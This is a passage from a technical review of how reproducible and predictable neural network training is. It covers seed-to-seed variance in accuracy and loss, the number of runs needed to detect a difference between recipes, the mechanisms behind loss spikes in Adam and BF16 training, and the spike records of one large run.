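In their larger experiment, Ly and Gong trained VGG-12, a 12-layer image network cut down to 12,036 weights, to recognise handwritten digits. They mislabelled half the training images, partly to make some of the network's units shrink towards zero sooner. They defined a run's destination by which units had shrunk almost to zero after 30 epochs. Runs from a 255 × 255 grid of starting points, on a flat slice through the space of possible weights, reached 1,772 different destinations.

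Around one of these starting points, pairs of runs ended at different points about 48% of the time. This rate barely changed as the two starts moved closer together, even when they differed only in the last bit. The uncertainty exponent was 0.000, give or take 0.002. Ly and Gong first ran this test on GPUs, the processors that do most neural network training, which can round the same sum differently from run to run. They then repeated it on CPUs with a fixed order of data, so that the same start always gave the same result. The exponent didn't change, so the GPUs' rounding did not cause the result.

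This fits riddling but doesn't prove it. Ordinary chaos could produce the same flat curve if even a difference in the last bit had time to grow to full size before the destination was settled. Telling the two apart would require starting points closer together than the computer can represent. Ly and Gong call riddling a "candidate" explanation.

The differences between the resulting networks also matter less than the number of networks suggests. Every start on the grid led to a network that generalised well, except those where all the weights shrank towards zero and left the network guessing at random. The networks that generalised had an average accuracy of 97.6%, with a spread of half a point. Two networks from nearly identical starts gave different answers on about 2.9% of images. Without the false labels, the figure was similar, at 3.5%, and fell to about 0.4% at a much lower learning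 rate.

BERT networks fine-tuned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones disagreed on 27% of reviews at a nearly optimal learning rate, even though they started out almost identical. There were only two possible answers, so one network was wrong each time they disagreed, and their average error rate across all the reviews must have been at least 13.5%. At a learning rate 500 times lower, they disagreed on only 0.1% of reviews but performed worse.

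### Is the destination undecidable?

A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer every case of it correctly, as with the halting problem. Ly and Gong note that undecidability can arise in idealised systems with riddled basins, but in the current version of their paper they claim only a "practical obstruction" to predicting real training.

The weaker claim is correct. The idealised question concerns where starting points with infinitely many digits end up after unlimited time. A real run starts from weights with a finite number of digits and stops after a fixed number of steps, so anyone with the seed and a deterministic computer can find where it ends up by carrying it out. This may take a lot of computation, but it always gives an answer.

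Riddling does limit which methods could predict the final network with less computation than training. A forecaster can't round the initial weights or rely on an earlier run that started from almost the same ones. She would need a shortcut that uses the exact starting state, as the formula for Rule 90 does, and nobody has one for training. If she only wants to know VGG-12's accuracy, she can estimate from a few earlier runs that it will probably be close to 97.6%.

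### When one weight decides success

That reassurance depends on nearly all training runs ending in a good network. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, studied a case in which most runs end in a bad one. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two keeps its present state, and every other cell is dead. A network with 25 weights can apply this rule perfectly, which Springer and Kenyon proved by setting the weights by hand.

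Only three of 64 networks of this size (about 4.7%) learned the rule from random initial weights. Springer and Kenyon then took initial weights that had led to success, flipped the sign of one weight chosen at random, and trained again. About 20% of 128 such attempts failed. Flipping between four and six signs was enough to make most attempts fail.

A sign flip in a network of 25 weights is a much bigger disturbance than a last-bit change in a network of thousands. Spare capacity also helps a great deal. When the network had three times as many filters in its hidden layers, it learned the rule from more than half of random starts. Large language models have far more spare capacity, which may be why their overall loss doesn't depend on a lucky start. It is less clear whether this holds for each ability, since a model might have only a few ways to learn a difficult skill.

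## How much repeated runs differ in loss and test scores

Summers and Dinneen found that networks trained from nearly identical starts disagree on many answers but have almost the same accuracy. Measuring the small differences in accuracy precisely, and finding out whether they reflect real differences in quality, takes many more runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times at each of several durations, changing only the seed. The networks sorted small photographs into ten classes, and he tested each on 10,000 photographs it had not trained on.

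| Epochs of training | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but the luckiest seeds scored above 95%, with about a tenth fewer errors. Training many networks and keeping the best one would gain almost nothing on new photographs, because the lucky seeds only happened to suit particular test photographs. Jordan showed this by splitting the test photographs into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the single best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

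### Independent errors

Jordan explained the spread by treating each photograph as a biased coin. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify photograph i. Suppose that a network's error on one photograph tells us nothing about its errors on the others. The test error is then the average of n independent coin flips, and its variance across runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

A photograph adds nothing to this sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong, and it adds the most if half the runs get it right. For the 64-epoch networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The independence assumption also fits individual photographs. One was classified correctly by 36.2% of networks and another by 60.7%. If the two were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

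If some networks are generally better than others, their errors will tend to rise and fall together, and test accuracy will vary more than the formula predicts. Jordan proved that the excess variance, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. After four epochs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points but the measured value was 0.56, so the real differences in quality between networks had a standard deviation of about 0.52 points. After 64 epochs, that standard deviation had fallen to 0.033 points.

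For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan could even predict the spread without repeating the run. He relied on a property called calibration: among the photographs that 30% of runs label as cats, about 30% really are cats. If calibration holds and real differences between runs are small, the variance of the test error is approximately

e / 2n

where e is the average error rate. An error rate of 5% on 10,000 photographs gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. Across 511 two-answer tasks that Jordan made by regrouping the ten classes, this formula accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the measured spreads. A single run gives a good estimate of e, so a researcher can sometimes learn the spread of a hundred runs from one of them.

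### When some runs really are better

Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and again found tiny real differences, with a standard deviation of 0.034 points. When he tested the same networks on sketches of the objects, the standard deviation rose to 0.257 points. With that much variation, a group of 50 runs will typically include two whose accuracies on sketches differ by more than a point. The standard deviation was about 0.18 points on two other collections that differed from the training photographs. Jordan did not know why unfamiliar data had this effect. The effect matters for forecasting behaviour because two models with equal scores on familiar material may still differ in situations that training did not cover.

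Jordan's other exception was unstable training. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, 1,000 times each, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but he estimated the real spread at only 0.21. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, and some of its runs differed by more than 15 points. Fine-tuning the larger model many times and keeping the best result would therefore give a developer a better model.

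A high learning rate can also cause real differences that are easy to miss. In the photograph task, average accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 0.5. Doubling the rate increased the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimated that the real variance grew fivefold. He conjectured that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that does not add much real variance. If so, tuning the learning rate for accuracy also keeps runs fairly repeatable, though a slightly higher rate could make them less so.

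### Repeated runs of language models

Repeating a language model's pretraining is much more expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 public runs to Pythia, an existing family of models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across the seeds of each size. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers, which they defined as runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, on the four tests where every size did better than guessing. They found only two, both at 410 million weights, and these were also the only runs with loss spikes. Two failures in ten runs is worrying for a developer who can do only one, but ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. By a standard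 calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The researchers also tried to predict which runs would do badly. They computed statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size, and fitted a model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The two outliers left the usual sequence of states long before their test scores fell. However, the researchers could reliably forecast the final score only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much compute. The forecasting method was also fitted to only ten runs at that size, including the two outliers, so it might work less well on new runs.

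Runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, that would mean two runs gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

The loss itself varies much less between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five models with 300 million weights were trained for several passes over the same 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of their final loss was 0.0082, or roughly 0.2% of the loss. Five runs give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, and the usual 95% confidence interval here is about 0.005 to 0.024.

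These models had also learned different things from the same data, so they made partly different mistakes, and averaging their predictions helped. When Kim and colleagues averaged the raw scores that several of the models gave to each possible next token, the combined prediction had a lower loss than any one model's. Averaging three models brought the loss below 3.43, the value that the researchers' fitted formula gives for a single, infinitely large model trained on the same tokens.

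### Why test scores vary more than the loss

A language model's loss averages over a very large number of tokens, while a benchmark may have only a few hundred questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and every run answers half of them the same way but has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the others right. Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points for the score. With 100 questions of the same kind, it would be 3.5 points. If the loss on each token varied independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over a million tokens would have a standard deviation of only 0.0005. Kim and colleagues measured more variation than that, which suggests that their models also differed slightly in overall quality.

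Scoring answers as right or wrong also magnifies small differences. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and changing the random seed lowers the probability it gives the correct one from 0.51 to 0.49. The loss on that answer rises by only 0.04, but the model now gets the question wrong.

A single change in a model's behaviour can also affect its answers to many questions at once, and then a longer test does little to reduce the difference between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with 36 billion weights, about 4 billion of them active for any one token, to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question benchmark. In the lowest-scoring run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.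 It also did much worse at logic. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead.

The standard deviation of the three scores was 4.4 points. Researchers usually report an error bar of ±3.4 points for a benchmark of this size, which covers only the variation due to which questions the benchmark contains. Kirouane and Petrocheilos judged the variation from training to be roughly twice as large, but they could not measure it well with three runs. Their 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Still, the two sources of error are separate, and researchers who train each model only once can report only the error from the choice of questions.

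Other behaviours hardly differed between the same three runs. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long, compared with about 1,000 for the original model. Someone who had seen one run could have predicted both behaviours in the next, but not its benchmark score. The Greek result is partly a ceiling effect, since the share of reasoning in Greek can't exceed 100%, but reasoning length had no such ceiling.

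Bias-related behaviour looked less stable in PolyPythias. Measures of gender stereotyping varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to small and badly constructed tests. Researchers need to know how reliable a behavioural test is before they can conclude from scattered results that the models themselves behave differently.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the size of difference to expect between repeated runs of the same recipe. If σ is the standard deviation across seeds, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ. Kim and colleagues' σ of 0.0082, rounded to 0.008, makes that about 0.011, so one pair in twenty will differ by more than 0.022. A researcher who trains each of two recipes once therefore can't be confident that a gap of 0.01 between them is real. Gaps that small can matter, because in the standard recipe that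 Kim and colleagues started from, a tenfold increase in the number of weights improved the loss by less than 0.1.

Repeating each recipe n times and comparing the averages reduces the standard deviation of the difference to σ√(2/n). A common standard asks for two things: no more than a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, so δ must be at least 2.8 times σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives

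n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

| Result | σ | Difference to detect (δ) | Runs of each recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, Kim and colleagues | 0.008 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Loss, Kim and colleagues | 0.008 | 0.01 | about 10 |
| Loss, Kim and colleagues | 0.008 | 0.005 | about 40 |
| Photograph accuracy, Jordan | 0.15 points | 0.2 points | 9 |
| Greek benchmark, Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 4.4 points | 3.2 points | 30 |

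Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula assumes that the researcher already knows σ. If she has to estimate it from the same three runs, she needs more runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks building new training datasets to fix an apparent lack of progress before they repeated a run with a new seed. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds, and they withdrew five conclusions. To meet their stricter standard of a 90% chance of detection, they would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe for their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one, which was more than they could run.

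Trying many recipes makes the problem worse. If a researcher tries 20 equally good recipes once each, then with σ = 0.008 the best will on average appear to beat the typical recipe by about 0.015. This lead is due to chance and, as with Jordan's lucky seeds, probably won't recur in a second run. Noise also affects forecasts fitted to small runs. When Kim and colleagues refitted their formula for the loss of an infinitely large model using three different seeds, the predicted loss changed by up to 0.02.

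Researchers can sometimes avoid repeating runs by testing one change in many settings. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, studied whether a language model benefits from a short first stage of training on artificial sequences of brackets. They trained nearly every configuration once. A single run of their model with 3 billion weights took about 1,136 GPU hours, so ten runs of every configuration would have taken a great deal of computing time. They reported how much the benefit varied between checkpoints in the second half of training, but checkpoints from one run share its seed, so this variation doesn't measure how much the benefit depends on the seed.

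The results across all 12 combinations of model size and data are better evidence. Training on brackets first beat an equally long first stage of ordinary text in 10 of them. If the two were equally good and the combinations independent, brackets would win at least 10 of the 12 by chance only about 2% of the time. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's findings also held up, a difference of 6.9 points between ways of organising the training. The difference was smaller than the range between seeds, but they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

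### Sharing a seed between recipes

An obvious way to reduce the noise is to give both recipes the same seed, so that a lucky start benefits both equally. If ρ is the correlation between the two recipes' results when they share a seed, the variance of the difference between two runs is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

Comparing two recipes on the same seeds would take a tenth as many runs as using different seeds if the recipes' scores had a correlation of 0.9. The method works only if a seed that is lucky for one recipe is also lucky for the other, which is unlikely because training is so sensitive.

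Jordan trained pairs of photograph classifiers with the same seed, but multiplied one randomly chosen weight in one network of each pair by 1.001 at the start. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test photographs, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data or the numerical precision of the first step had a similar effect. A new learning rate or network design alters the calculation far more than these changes do, so using the same seed will usually do little to make two such networks more alike after a long run.

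Fixing only part of the randomness doesn't reduce the variation much either. Jordan's 64-epoch runs had a standard deviation of 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when everything varied. Kim and colleagues found a standard deviation in the loss of 0.0076 when they varied only the initial weights, 0.0072 when they varied only the data order, and 0.0082 when they varied both. If these estimates are accurate, fixing the data order would remove about 14% of the variance and fixing the initial weights about 23%. With five runs in each group, these reductions could be due to chance.

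Sharing a seed is more useful for short runs. In Jordan's four-epoch runs, varying only the initial weights reduced the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.38 points, since small differences had less time to grow. Reusing a seed is still worthwhile because many proxy runs are short and it takes no extra compute. But researchers who assume it removes the noise will run too few repeats.

### The largest runs

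Developers almost never train a frontier-size model twice with the same recipe, so they have not directly measured how much its results would vary. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost. They mention an earlier project in which Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute, the main training stage of K2-Horizon's largest model used more than 200 times as much compute as one of those runs.

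Both outlier runs in PolyPythias occurred at the largest of its five model sizes, so a developer who had repeated only the four smaller sizes would have seen no outliers in 40 runs. Larger models might still vary less than small ones, because they have spare capacity.

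## Why training loss spikes and diverges

The two outlying runs in PolyPythias were the only ones with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Many spikes recover within a few steps, but in the worst cases the loss never comes back down, which is called divergence. A sceptic can argue that researchers can only discover these failures by doing the large run, so it matters whether they know what causes the failures and can reproduce them in small models.

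### Steps that overshoot

The simplest cause is a step that is too long for the shape of the loss. Suppose the loss is ½hx², where x is a weight's distance from its best value and h is the curvature. The gradient is then hx, and a step with learning rate η gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηhxₜ = (1 − ηh)xₜ

The factor 1 − ηh determines how the gap between two nearby runs changes at each step. If the curvature h is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so 2/η is the stability threshold.

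*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a loss that has a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in another. With a learning rate of 0.09, the threshold is about 22.2, above both curvatures, so gradient descent converges in both directions. With a learning rate of 0.11, the threshold drops to about 18.2. Gradient descent still converges in the gentle direction, but each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −1.2. After ten steps, that error is about six times as large and adds about 38 times as much to the loss.

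This growth would never stop on a true quadratic, but the curvature of a network's loss changes as the weights move, and Cohen and colleagues found that training usually doesn't diverge after crossing the threshold. They trained networks using all the data at every step and tracked the curvature in the steepest direction, which they call the sharpness. It kept rising until it reached about 2/η. In one network with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness crossed the threshold of 200 and the weights began to swing more and more widely along the steepest direction. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, then recovered and kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed close to the threshold.

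They named this regime the edge of stability. A low enough learning rate avoids it, but in one comparison training then took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. Nobody knew at the time why the sharpness rises or why training doesn't diverge. Farid describes a later explanation of the second puzzle, by Damian and colleagues, which fits in two equations:

qₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ)qₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(α − cqₜ²)

Here q is the position along the steepest direction and λ is the curvature in that direction. The constant α is how fast training would otherwise raise the curvature, and c is how strongly wide swings lower it. Once λ passes 2/η, the swings grow until cq² is larger than α. The curvature then falls back below the threshold and the swings shrink.

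This model covers a single steep direction. In a small transformer that Farid trained, between two and six directions were above the threshold at once, and training still made progress. So a curvature above 2/η doesn't by itself show that a run is about to fail. In practice, each step also uses a random batch, which keeps the sharpness from settling at a fixed value.

### A spike in two weights

Farid works through a complete spike in a model with only two weights, which Lewkowycz and colleagues introduced in 2020. Training tries to make the product of the weights equal 1, so the loss is

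L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a perfect solution, and these pairs form a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². It has a minimum of 2 where both weights are 1, and it increases as the weights move apart. With a learning rate of 0.95, the threshold is 2/0.95, or about 2.11, so only a short stretch of the valley is stable.

Training starts near w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4, where the curvature is 2.74. The product of the weights, about 0.64, is too low. The first step overshoots to about 1.65, and the second overshoots further in the other direction, to about −0.14. These two steps raise the loss tenfold, from 0.064 to 0.66, but they also move the weights towards the flatter part of the valley. The third step gives a product of about 1.16. The swings then die down, and the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01.

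The run was able to recover without intervention because its steps were stable in part of the valley, and it ended there. With a learning rate above 1, the threshold would be below 2 and the steps would not be stable anywhere in the valley.

### Adam's slow memory

Adam is the refinement of gradient descent that developers usually use to train language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average v of the squared gradient g²:

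vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients, so weights with small gradients still move at a useful speed. The hyperparameter β₂ controls how quickly past gradients lose influence on this average. Their influence halves after about 690 steps if β₂ is 0.999, and after about 14 steps if it is 0.95.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that spikes occur because v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, responds too slowly when gradients grow. As training reduces the loss, the gradients shrink and so does v, which makes Adam's steps longer relative to the gradient. Eventually the steps become unstable and the gradients start to grow. Larger gradients should raise v and shorten the steps, but v still mostly reflects the earlier, smaller gradients,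 so it keeps falling while the loss climbs. The spike ends only when the gradients are large enough to pull v back up.

The researchers first tested this on the loss ½x², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Ordinary gradient descent converges on it at any learning rate below 2, but Adam produced spikes at far lower rates. The ratio η/√v acts as Adam's real learning rate here, and their theory puts its threshold at

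2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ controls how long Adam averages the gradient itself. The usual β₁ of 0.9 gives 38, and the spikes did begin when the ratio reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. In one run with a β₂ of 0.99, Adam crossed the threshold at step 782, and v didn't recover until step 845. When the researchers lowered β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.5, v kept up with the gradients and the loss merely oscillated.

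They found the same pattern in real networks. A language model with about 10 million weights had seven spikes, and before each one, v shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step in some layers. This is almost equal to β₂, which was 0.999, as expected if new gradients added almost nothing to the average. They then trained a model with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens. It had several spikes with β₂ at 0.999 and fewer with lower values. Around one spike they examined closely, the gradients in some layers shrank beforehand, and the curvature along the gradient then passed the threshold.

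The obvious remedy is to lower β₂, which makes v depend more on recent gradients. Another is to raise ε, a tiny constant that Adam adds to √v before dividing, which limits how far a shrinking v can lengthen the steps. In a small network, raising ε to 0.1 just as a spike began removed the spike. Lowering the learning rate over time is less reliable. Bai and colleagues proved that, for the loss ½x², a common kind of gradual decrease can't keep Adam stable throughout training if β₂ is close enough to 1.

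The same lag explains why some spikes occur at predictable times. Developers sometimes increase the batch size partway through training and raise the learning rate to match. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a method for choosing batch sizes during training, reports spikes at these changes. Adam's average still reflects the gradients of the smaller batches, so its steps are too long until the average catches up. The loss recovered from these spikes within a few steps, but the same runs also spiked at other times.

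Many developers already set β₂ to 0.95 or lower, so the lag can't be the whole explanation for the spikes they still see.

### Logits that grow too large

Logits are the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit for option i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(zⱼ)

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which use this formula in two places. One is attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. The network computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token. The dot product of the two vectors is the logit that determines how much attention the earlier token gets. With logits of 1 and 2, the second token gets 2.7 times as much attention as the first. If both logits become ten times larger, it gets 22,000 times as much, leaving almost none for the first.

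Researchers had seen large models fail as their attention logits grew. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate. The remedy developers used on large models, normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them, also worked on the small ones. It stops the logits from growing simply because the vectors get longer. With this change, a model with 1.2 billion weights could train at a learning rate of 0.3.

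Transformers also use the softmax formula at the output, to give every possible next token a probability. Adding the same number to all the output logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop their overall level from drifting. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this drift in a model with only 2.4 million weights. The usual remedy is the z-loss, an added penalty of λ(ln Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Raising every logit by 1 also raises ln Z by 1, so the penalty keeps the overall level near zero. With the common λ of 0.0001, it adds 0.01 to the loss when ln Z is 10 and 1.0 when ln Z is 100.

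The scale of the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, may also matter. Farid cites work by Takase and colleagues on how large the embeddings and the connections between layers must be to prevent spikes. One plausible reason is that normalisation layers divide their input by its size, so the same change alters the output more when the input is small, which makes gradients larger. The remedy would be to choose an initial scale that keeps these inputs from starting out too small.

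### Rounding errors and time bombs

Drifting output logits can harm training, even though a shared shift changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients in exact arithmetic. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) traces the harm to rounding. Developers do most of the arithmetic in BF16, a fast format that stores numbers to only two or three significant digits. BF16 can represent numbers about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. Logits of 1.0 and 1.2 are therefore distinct, but if both drift up by 99, they round to 100 and the model gives the two tokens equal probability.

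Adam causes the average logit to drift slowly. On each training example, the gradient pushes the correct token's logit up and the others down by the same total amount. Adam divides these pushes by different amounts for common and rare tokens, so they no longer cancel. The drift has more time to build up in longer training runs.

This can produce what Chen and colleagues call a time-bomb spike. They trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times as much data as a well-known rule for compute-efficient training recommends. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the loss of the run with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered. A developer looking only at the losses halfway through would have had no reason to worry about either run.

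The researchers tested whether rounding was responsible by changing only the precision of the last layer in models with 28 million weights. Runs that stored and multiplied this layer's weights in BF16 failed first. Runs that stored them in FP32, a more precise format, but multiplied them in BF16 failed later. Runs that used FP32 for everything in this layer stayed stable with all five seeds. The logits grew in these stable runs too, so growth alone wasn't enough to ruin training. This is strong evidence that rounding matters, though the FP32 runs might have failed if they had continued for longer.

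Using FP32 for the last layer is slow and takes a lot of memory. The z-loss adds little overhead and also prevented the failures. Subtracting the average output vector after each step worked too, as did replacing Adam in the last layer with gradient descent with momentum, whose updates to the output vectors still cancel. All three methods kept the logits small enough for BF16 to represent well.

Chen and colleagues also studied fast spikes, after which the loss recovers. Skipping the batch that triggered a spike only delayed the next one, so the spikes depended on the state of the run as well as the data. In five pairs of runs with matching seeds, the fast spikes were much smaller when the normalisation layers could learn how much to scale their outputs. The time bombs appeared even in models with this learned scaling.

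All these runs normalised their queries and keys, set β₂ to 0.95 and used gradient clipping, but some still failed. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit, here 1. On the quadratic with curvature 20 and a learning rate of 0.11, it would stop the swings from growing without limit, but the weight would keep bouncing by 0.11 at each step instead of converging. Clipping limits the damage from a sudden large gradient, but it doesn't lower the curvature, update Adam's average or stop a slow drift. *K2-Horizon* reports that the length of the gradient gives little warning of a spike, so clipping may also act late.

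### Known causes and unknown dates

These results count against the sceptic's premise that large runs fail in ways that don't appear in small runs. By the usual rule of thumb, each of the 28-million-weight runs used about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/700,000 of the number used in the main stage of K2-Horizon's largest model. Yet these small runs developed a failure that could ruin months of training, and researchers could test remedies on them. If every kind of spike could be reproduced and studied this way, spikes would be an engineering problem that developers could largely solve before starting a large run.

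The results from small models call for caution because the researchers had to raise the learning rate far above normal to make those models fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully carry over to spikes that arise naturally in larger models. Small runs are good for explaining a known failure, but it is less clear that they would have revealed it first. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced problems that other researchers had already encountered in large models, and the z-loss came from the training of PaLM, a large Google model.

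Farid still lists the cause of spikes in large pretraining runs as an open problem. Spikes could occur when training crosses the stability threshold, as in the two-weight example, or when noise throws the weights out of one valley and into another. Each kind should leave a different pattern in the curvature just before the spike, so researchers could classify spikes using public checkpoints. However, tracking the curvature takes a lot of computation, and Bai and colleagues found it demanding for models much above 200 million weights. Not knowing the cause does not support the claim that spikes are unpredictable in principle.

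The exact timing of loss spikes may be impossible to predict without doing most of the training run. In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) trained language models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The small ups and downs of the loss matched across runs because they came from the data, but the spikes occurred at different steps.

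The researchers found similar behaviour in linear regression, which has no hidden layers and whose loss has constant curvature. The sizes of the inputs followed a power law. When the hundredth input was typically about a quarter of the size of the first, too high a learning rate made the loss diverge without spikes. When it was about 63 times smaller, spikes appeared at learning rates too low to cause divergence. In the second case, the loss averaged over many runs is still smooth and predictable, but single runs can depart from it at random, however large the model.

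A forecaster may therefore be able to estimate how prone a run is to spikes without knowing when they will come. Tian and Paquette did something like this when they simulated each layer of a language model from a checkpoint and correctly predicted spiky behaviour when β₂ was close to 1. Predicting a particular spike is harder. Bai and colleagues found an indicator that matched all seven spikes in their 10-million-weight model. It identifies spikes well but gives almost no time to prevent them, because the curvature along the gradient must stay above the threshold for three steps in a row, including the step after the one in question.

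For forecasting the final loss, whether a run recovers from a spike matters much more than when the spike occurs. Bai and colleagues sort spikes into four types, from neutral to catastrophic, but can't yet distinguish the types precisely. Time bombs are the most serious for a forecaster, but they also give more warning, because the rounding error in the last layer grows by orders of magnitude before the loss rises. A developer can measure this error during the run or look for it beforehand in a small model. The small model has to train on far more tokens per weight than usual, because a short proxy run would end before the drift did any harm.

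## How large runs recover from loss spikes

When a spike doesn't subside by itself, developers can restart from the latest checkpoint or roll back to an earlier one. Both throw away finished steps, so a run with many spikes uses more compute than planned. *K2-Horizon* gives an unusually full count of spikes, covering six models and including spikes on branches of training that the K2 Team later discarded.

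### Detecting a spike

To count spikes after the fact, the K2 Team compared the loss at each step with its recent history:

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 MADₜ)

Here yₜ is the loss at step t, and mₜ is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. MADₜ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the loss and its running median in that window. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Medians are used because a few very large losses hardly change them. A spike begins when z rises above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one small spike on the largest model, the loss reached 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89, which gave a z of about 15, so a z of 5 meant a loss only about 0.06 above the baseline.

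A separate program monitored this flagship model during training. Every 30 minutes it read the last 35 minutes of losses and looked for ten consecutive steps that were all above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it resumed the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. Together, the two conditions kept it from reacting to a single bad step or a slight rise. A looser test, with five steps above 0.95 and at least one above 0.99, only alerted the engineers. These thresholds suited a normal loss of about 0.9, so the engineers had to reset them if it changed.

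### The flagship's spikes

The flagship's main stage of training had two phases with different data. In the 210,000 steps of phase 1, the K2 Team counted 83 spikes on the accepted path (the one that led to the final model) and 184 on discarded branches. In the 240,000 steps of phase 2, it counted 71 on the accepted path and 38 on discarded branches.

Half of the phase 1 spikes lasted four steps or fewer, too short to trigger the monitor, but some were severe. At step 84,114 the loss began to climb from about 0.9, and it reached 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high more than 400 steps after the spike began. The team restarted training from step 82,001, and the second attempt passed the same point without a spike.

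The team usually responded to a spike by restarting from the latest checkpoint. It went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, 29 of them in phase 1. Of these rollbacks, 35 followed a spike. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps.

### A spike that kept coming back

Late in phase 1, near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same step. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between there and step 199,542.

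The engineers then rolled back to step 196,000. This time the run passed the trouble spot, and so did four later resumes from step 199,500, which presumably used the checkpoint saved there on the new path. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past the last of these only after a rollback to step 200,000. Each replayed spike counts separately, so this stretch may account for a good share of the 184 spikes on discarded branches.

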